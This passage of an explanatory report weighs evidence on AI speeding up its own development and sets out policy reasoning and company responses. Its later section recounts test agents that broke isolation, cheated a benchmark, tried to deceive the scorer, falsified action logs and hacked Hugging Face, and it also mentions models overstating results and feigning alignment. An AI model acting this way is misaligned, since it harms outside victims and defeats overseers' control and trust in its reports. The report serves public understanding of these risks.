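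The new slope covers only a few months of releases, and OpenAI published figures for just 13 models. Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit and think more data would help interpret the change. Release dates add some noise, because a company that shortens the wait between training and release will appear to progress faster.

The measurement may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the acceleration. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. That change came too early to cause the break in 2026, but it could have distorted the slower trend before it. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 model on the same sample with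 the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the low losses are not unique to OpenAI's models.

Even if the acceleration is real, OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only to a smaller extent to automation, according to a footnote to Pachocki's post. OpenAI also states there that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The sevenfold figure is therefore weak evidence for the feedback loop, although the footnote suggests that the loop may have begun.

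A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on AECI, an index Anthropic uses to combine results from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

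thezvi sees the same pattern over a longer period. Pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from other kinds of training. After such a long flat stretch, renewed investment in pretraining could produce a steep fall in loss without any help from AI.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic provided better evidence about causes by giving METR access to internal data for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere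 from 1.3 to 3 times.

Much of the case depends on AECI scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

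The doubling depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR itself warned that the index measures tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also said the estimate could be too low, because automating more of the research might speed up progress further.

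Anthropic's staff believed the effect was much larger. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the whole company's. Greenblatt's formula implies that, with unchanged computing power, twelve times the labour would make the company's progress only about four times as fast. That is still double METR's estimate, so the staff probably also overrate their own gains.

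Measures of output need similar discounting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates from this figure that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive, far less than eight times.

Three objections concern METR's explanation for the doubling. One is that Anthropic may have caught up with an older advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of its four measures of capability began to rise two to three times as fast when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with much more reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

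The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied this to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's jump should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, with large-scale reasoning training arriving later at Anthropic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier considered whether AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive, and found other explanations more plausible.

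According to 80,000 Hours, METR argues that a research breakthrough, new data or a burst of hiring might have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for so long. The comparison with OpenAI weakens that argument, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted and the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it.

Tadepalli objects that METR's conclusion about computing power covers only the growth of training compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. When Tadepalli includes these computers, AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80% to less than half. AI may still be the reason the company buys them, but a feedback loop that needs them is limited by how fast the company can get chips and electricity.

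Outsiders also cannot check the figure of 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help competitors. METR said much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

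Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR could not determine whether they had, even with the company's internal data.

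### Evidence that research still depends on people

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

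Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression on 29 November. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The term also covers partial help from AI, so the two statements may be compatible. The October finding is better evidence because it came with measurements, but it may no longer describe the laboratory's latest work.

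Epoch AI tested research ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one recently developed by human researchers, which neither model had seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

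Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and models have improved since. In both studies, though, the models could write and run the experiments but did not produce research that matched the human standard. This is what one would expect if judgement is currently the main limit.

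AI also does worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes there. It shows that real tasks are messier, and that the length of task AI can finish is much shorter than METR's benchmark trend implies. The comparison largely leaves out Anthropic, the company with the clearest acceleration, which has not published comparable figures. Similarly, a March 2026 METR study found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on a well-known coding benchmark.

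### How informed people read the evidence

The best-known forecast that depends on the feedback loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI has tripled the pace of a leading company's algorithmic research by January 2027 and takes over its coding in March, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. In December 2025 the group released a new model that pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by about three years, mainly because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. According to Naam, the group's recent updates still project a fairly early date.

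METR's report on Anthropic made the original dates look less extreme to some readers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that a doubling is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule and that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, which supports the extrapolation. But it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

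Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the data on real tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Kwa's February forecast, also listed in METR's notes, falls between these views. Kwa used a simplified version of the *AI 2027* group's newer model and predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

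In November, Patel came to expect superintelligence much sooner, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, much earlier than the median expert in the LEAP survey expects AGI.

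Pachocki draws the same parallel, writing that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The parallel is imperfect because a computer can check a mathematical proof without any experiment, while an idea about pretraining may need an expensive run to test. Pachocki concedes that the field depends more on experiments, but says researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, AI could find them with the computers that companies already have.

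Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, partly because the dates refer to different events and partly because Erdil takes the fast scenario seriously. A policymaker who accepted Erdil's forecast would still have to plan for the chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years.

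The best way to distinguish these views is to see whether the speed-up keeps growing from one generation of models to the next when computing power for research grows no faster than before. If the feedback loop is strong, Anthropic should go from twice its old pace to three or four times its old pace, and then further. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, the pace should stay at roughly double. If computing power is the main constraint, progress should speed up only when the company adds computers more quickly. The first result would favour Patel and *AI 2027*, and either of the others would fit Erdil's median better.

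Only the companies have the data to check this now. Davidson asks them to publish figures on how their algorithms perform at different scales, but the redactions in METR's report suggest they may be reluctant. Outsiders can measure research ability instead. In July METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI agents make the same progress on a task. If AI agents make more progress than people with $1,000 but less with $10,000, the horizon lies between the two. If the horizon rose to the cost of a real research project, that would suggest that a lack of judgement no longer holds AI back. Evaluators would need to keep finding problems whose solutions the models have not seen, because nobody can tell whether a model that already knows a method could have invented it.

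## How to choose policy when forecasts disagree

People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, can still agree on what to do about it. A government choosing a measure only needs to know whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost. A cheap measure can be justified under a wide range of forecasts.

### The break-even rule

A measure is worth taking when

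probability of the danger × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of the measure

Suppose a disaster would cost 100 and a measure would prevent a tenth of that loss, so it would save 10 if the disaster were certain. If the measure costs 1, it breaks even when the probability of disaster is 10%. If it costs 0.2, it breaks even at 2%. A forecaster who puts the probability at 40% should accept either version, while one who puts it at 5% should accept only the cheaper one. They can agree on the cheaper version without settling whose forecast is right.

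Some people will reject a policy even if its price is low. Sceptics who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.12% should pay no more than 0.012, assuming the same loss and the same share averted.

People can disagree about the other inputs too. If someone counts human extinction as a loss of a million instead of 100, a measure costing 1 breaks even at a probability of 0.001%. Almost any measure that helps is then worth taking, and the remaining question is whether a measure helps at all. Some may do harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic interventions against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A measure that increases the danger isn't justified, however probable the danger is.

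Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the first input. A July 2024 essay they list in *At a glance* argues that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. One answer is to calculate the break-even probability first, then ask whether there is good reason to think the danger is clearly below it. This requires less precision than an exact forecast. But someone who can't tell whether the danger is 0.1% or 10% still doesn't know whether it is above or below a break-even probability of 2%.

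### Lead time, reversibility and the value of waiting

The simple rule assumes that a measure works at once. Suppose the version costing 1 takes four years to set up, and the forecaster at 40% thinks half of that chance falls within those four years. The measure can then act on only the remaining 20 percentage points, which is still above the break-even point of 10%. If three-quarters of the chance fell within the four years, the measure would just break even. Someone with very short timelines may therefore be right to reject a slow law that someone with longer timelines would support. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is right, a law that takes over three years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did, would come too late.

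A government's mistakes do less harm when it can undo them. A rule that does the same harm every year does a tenth as much in total if legislators repeal it after two years instead of twenty. The United States once imposed export controls on encryption software, and courts and the executive branch eventually rolled them back. Other powers last longer, so when evidence is weak, it is safer to pass a law that expires unless legislators renew it. Inaction can also have irreversible effects. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies.

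Waiting has some value if it brings better evidence. Suppose a one-year study could establish for certain whether the disaster is coming. The forecaster at 5% would not pay 1 for the measure today, but would after a positive result, for a net gain of 9. A 5% chance of gaining 9 is worth 0.45, so this forecaster should spend up to that much on the study, provided the disaster can't strike before it ends. The forecaster at 40% gains 3 on average by acting immediately. If 10 of those 40 percentage points are the chance of disaster during the study, waiting leaves a 30% chance of gaining 9, which is worth only 2.7, so it is better to act now.

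Real studies are less conclusive than this imaginary one. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it had supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### Duties that reveal information

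Disclosure is a small burden compared with a restriction on development, and it helps everyone judge the more burdensome measures. Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. The policy sometimes requires outside experts to review a version with few or no redactions. California, New York and the EU have begun to require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

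Transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers have support on both sides of the argument about superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan count all three as common ground with people who fear AI far more than they do, but noted in May 2026 that the US federal government had not yet taken concrete action on any of them.

A disclosure requirement prevents harm only if someone acts on the information, and companies may withhold the most useful parts, as Anthropic did with METR's report on the pace of its research.

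### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains if-then commitments, an idea he helped METR develop in 2023. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its release or further development will wait until certain safeguards are in place. Regulators could impose the same condition by law.

In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that a better than 10% chance of success might be too high. A developer whose model reached that level could release it only in a form that reliably prevented even a determined user from getting such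 help. The developer would also have to store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do both should not release or even keep the model.

People with different timelines can accept a commitment to add safeguards if a model has a given capability, because most of the cost arises only if the capability appears. Someone who expects it next year expects to pay for safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. To sign, they only have to agree that the safeguards would be worth their cost if a model had the capability.

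Measuring the capability is harder. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to build a weapon, some with a model's help and some without, but nobody could run that experiment safely. They can substitute harmless organisms, but this is slow and expensive, so they usually just test a model with questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these is much easier than coaching a novice through the whole process, so a model that fails is probably far from the trigger, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Developers can allow for this by introducing safeguards while the capability still seems some way off.

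In a second essay, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for starting before the science is ready. He explains that nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of known failures and drug regulators can test for effects defined in advance, but nobody can collect such data on AI systems that do not exist yet. A mature understanding of their risks could take decades. He proposes that companies treat safety commitments like products, publishing an early version and improving it as they find faults. He wants critics to focus less on the first version's rigor and more on how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

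Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. In 2024 he hoped that outside audits and industry standards would follow within one to two years, and that governments could then base regulation on what had proved practical.

### How the commitments worked in practice

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, credits the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He believes this work, which needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, would not have succeeded without something very like the policy.

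The triggers worked less well. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had expected a clear line that would persuade governments to act when a model crossed it. Instead he found a wide grey zone where nobody could show that a model was either safe or dangerous.

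The next level of safeguards was also out of reach. It would have required Anthropic to protect its models' weights against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He does not think a responsible company should slow down while its competitors carry on. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced many of its firm conditions with public goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. Karnofsky, who led the change, now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed.

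Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the company dropped a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that pretends to be aligned. Models have since done this or come close, and the essay argues that companies should therefore pause now. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and helped to loosen its obligations, so his conclusion should be treated with caution, but the ambiguous test results he reports are still a real problem.

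Many of these difficulties arise because the commitments are voluntary. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI gave itself permission in 2025 to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without them. A law that covered every developer would remove that excuse, at least within one country, but it would not make the tests any clearer. Rodriguez also reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its model Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. A rule that allows release unless tests prove danger would have permitted this, while one that requires proof of safety first would have stopped it. An if-then commitment has to specify which rule applies, because inconclusive results are common.

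### Preparing to act later

Governments and companies can also do the slow work in advance, so that a later decision takes effect quickly. They can train independent auditors, draft emergency rules or improve the security of the computers that hold model weights. Karnofsky notes that strong security helps against many threats, perhaps including some that nobody has thought of.

Preparation is valuable mainly because it shortens lead time. In the earlier example, a four-year delay meant the measure could affect only 20 of the forecaster's 40 percentage points. If preparation cut the delay to one year, and 5 points fell within that year, the measure could affect 35. The extra 15 points would be worth 1.5, more than the measure costs.

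Some preparation has to begin long before anyone can show it is necessary. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which concludes that nobody can yet protect model weights against the most capable state attackers and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic has also promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk increases. Legislators could debate the stricter policies before they need them. However, a government with such powers ready may use them too early or for other purposes.

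### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to be as important as electricity but to spread slowly, because businesses must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the transformation would take decades, not months or years. A columnist gives an example of this slow spread in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026). OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts on 377 previously unresolved mathematical questions, yet the columnist's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer.

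Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They argue that the risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Tools that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. AI may supply information for a biological attack, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also works against attackers who never use AI.

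Kapoor and Narayanan find restrictions on AI models much less promising. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and competitors can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous capability scarce, a government would have to license models and control which ones developers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that it would then need similar powers over each new digital technology, until it had permanent authority over what citizens may build and research. A society that relied on such controls would also be vulnerable if a technical advance suddenly made powerful models cheap to train.

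Under the break-even rule, this is an argument that restrictions have large downsides and prevent little harm. It still allows modest restrictions. The two authors think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take rapid progress in AI more seriously in their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL, on 10 November. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement so that society gets early warning. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, and say that resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

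In May, the journalist Derek Thompson replied to the original thesis with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), which asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but disagrees about risk, because new models can have dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee. He thinks this could justify preventing companies from selling some products. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, objects that a gradual impact does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology must not let its defences fall behind its adversaries' weapons.

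Resilience is useful under almost any forecast, but it takes time to build. It requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at these things. Resilience also only partly addresses loss of control. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would limit what a hostile AI system could do, but they would not help a company correct a system that had begun to resist its developers.

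### Which economic policies experts favour

Economic policy offers a test of whether people with different forecasts can agree on measures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey covered six possible US policies, five of which would help workers or redistribute money. The table shows the share of each group that supported these five with at most minor changes.

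| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, up to $25,000 a year | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

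The sixth was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI research and infrastructure. Among economists, 55.8% supported it.

Karger and colleagues asked what each policy would achieve by 2030, both on respondents' ordinary expectations and if AI progress were rapid, but they did not ask whether people would change their minds if AI advanced faster. The median economist expected the Manhattan Project to raise annual growth the most, by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points depending on the pace of AI. Retraining would add 0.1 points to growth on ordinary expectations and raise the share of adults in the labour force by 0.5 points. A basic income would lower that share by 2 points at either pace. Better unemployment benefits would change neither measure, but most economists still wanted them, some because they thought the benefits would support social stability.

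Majorities in every group supported retraining, so people did not need to agree on a forecast to support it. But several economists doubted that such programmes could keep up if progress were rapid. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The survey also included no policy to restrict AI development, so it can't show whether experts would agree on one.

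A finding by Karger and colleagues suggests a limit to if-then commitments, at least in economic policy. They calculated that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. A capability trigger lets people postpone the argument about timing, but many of these experts would still disagree about the right response once a model reached the trigger.

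## How AI companies and their staff have changed their plans

In 2025 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reorganised or committed very large sums to build superintelligence, or the automated researchers that might lead to it. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, and Microsoft had drafted rules to keep its models under human control. Much of the change followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during testing.

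### Superintelligence as a company goal

Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had run Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49% of that company. A month later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was now in sight.

That autumn, OpenAI set dates for automating AI research. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki planned an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Full recursive self-improvement would need such a researcher. OpenAI had also committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. Less than a year later, Kahn (2026), in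 *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki was warning of growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down.

Microsoft started later because its partnership with OpenAI had barred it from developing AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Bloomberg that the company had accepted this restriction in exchange for OpenAI's latest models and that a new agreement lifted it in October 2025, according to CNews' *Microsoft пообещала прекратить разработку сверхинтеллекта, если он станет угрозой для человечества* (2025).

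The next month, Suleyman formed a superintelligence team at Microsoft. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes the team's goal as AI with limited autonomy that works on particular problems and stays under human control. His example is a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's diagnostic puzzles, while doctors solve about 20% at most. Such a system is too narrow to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and Suleyman expects narrow systems to be easier to contain. But Microsoft is also building broader systems. Its main model of June 2026, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model that handles both software engineering and advanced mathematics.

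Suleyman admitted that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee the safety of a system that is smarter than people and keeps improving. In December he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape control. Taken literally, the promise would rule out superintelligence until somebody found such a guarantee, so how much it restricts Microsoft depends on how much doubt about control he will accept.

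In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft should guide development from 2027. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from human reviewers. If it can't complete a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task.

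Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* describes the rulebook's order of priority. Absolute constraints, such as those on weapons capable of mass harm, come first, followed by the policies of the business that deploys the model and then the wishes of the individual user. An airline's assistant would therefore follow the airline's refund policy even if a passenger objected, but the airline could not instruct it to help design a weapon.

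Microsoft also declares that its models are not conscious and rejects the idea that AI could have rights, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Microsoft had worked on the draft for five to six months, so the work began before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Suleyman called that attack "a warning shot" and said the laboratories should now coordinate. After six weeks of public comment, Microsoft plans to use the code to train its models.

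### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

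Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a universal cheat within four hours. But they expected the scoring system to also check how they had reached their answers, so they spent days trying to deceive it or tamper with it. The attack grew out of this effort, and the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they expected.

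The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to further agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assignment, though at least one considered it malicious and refused.

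The agents used deception and intrusion to get a passing score, which did not require any goal beyond the task. This fits Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, although self-preservation does not explain why some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others.

The incident changed minds partly because it had a real victim, whereas earlier evidence on loss of control came mostly from artificial tests. It also happened inside the company before release, so safeguards added to a finished product could not have prevented it. OpenAI concluded in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

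Other companies soon found similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company, and Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests.

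METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not investigate earlier incidents in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report points out. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as plane crash investigators.

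### The employees' statement

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, staff at the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society may need more time, but that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

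The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi writes that this choice, and the use of "pacing" instead of "pause", attracted people who would not have signed a stronger text, but thezvi wanted the letter to be more explicit about the danger of extinction.

The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, and thezvi gives 1,224. The signatories include Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen at OpenAI, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and senior executives at Google and Google DeepMind. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories at three companies with their staff totals on LinkedIn. He found that 546 people had signed at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). Anthropic supplied half of these signatures but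 has about a fifth of the three companies' combined staff. thezvi noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously absent.

These percentages do not measure opinion within the companies, because some employees may not have seen the statement or may have feared for their jobs, and thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. But the signatures show that many of the people who direct the research take the feedback loop seriously.

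Several signatories expressed doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved.

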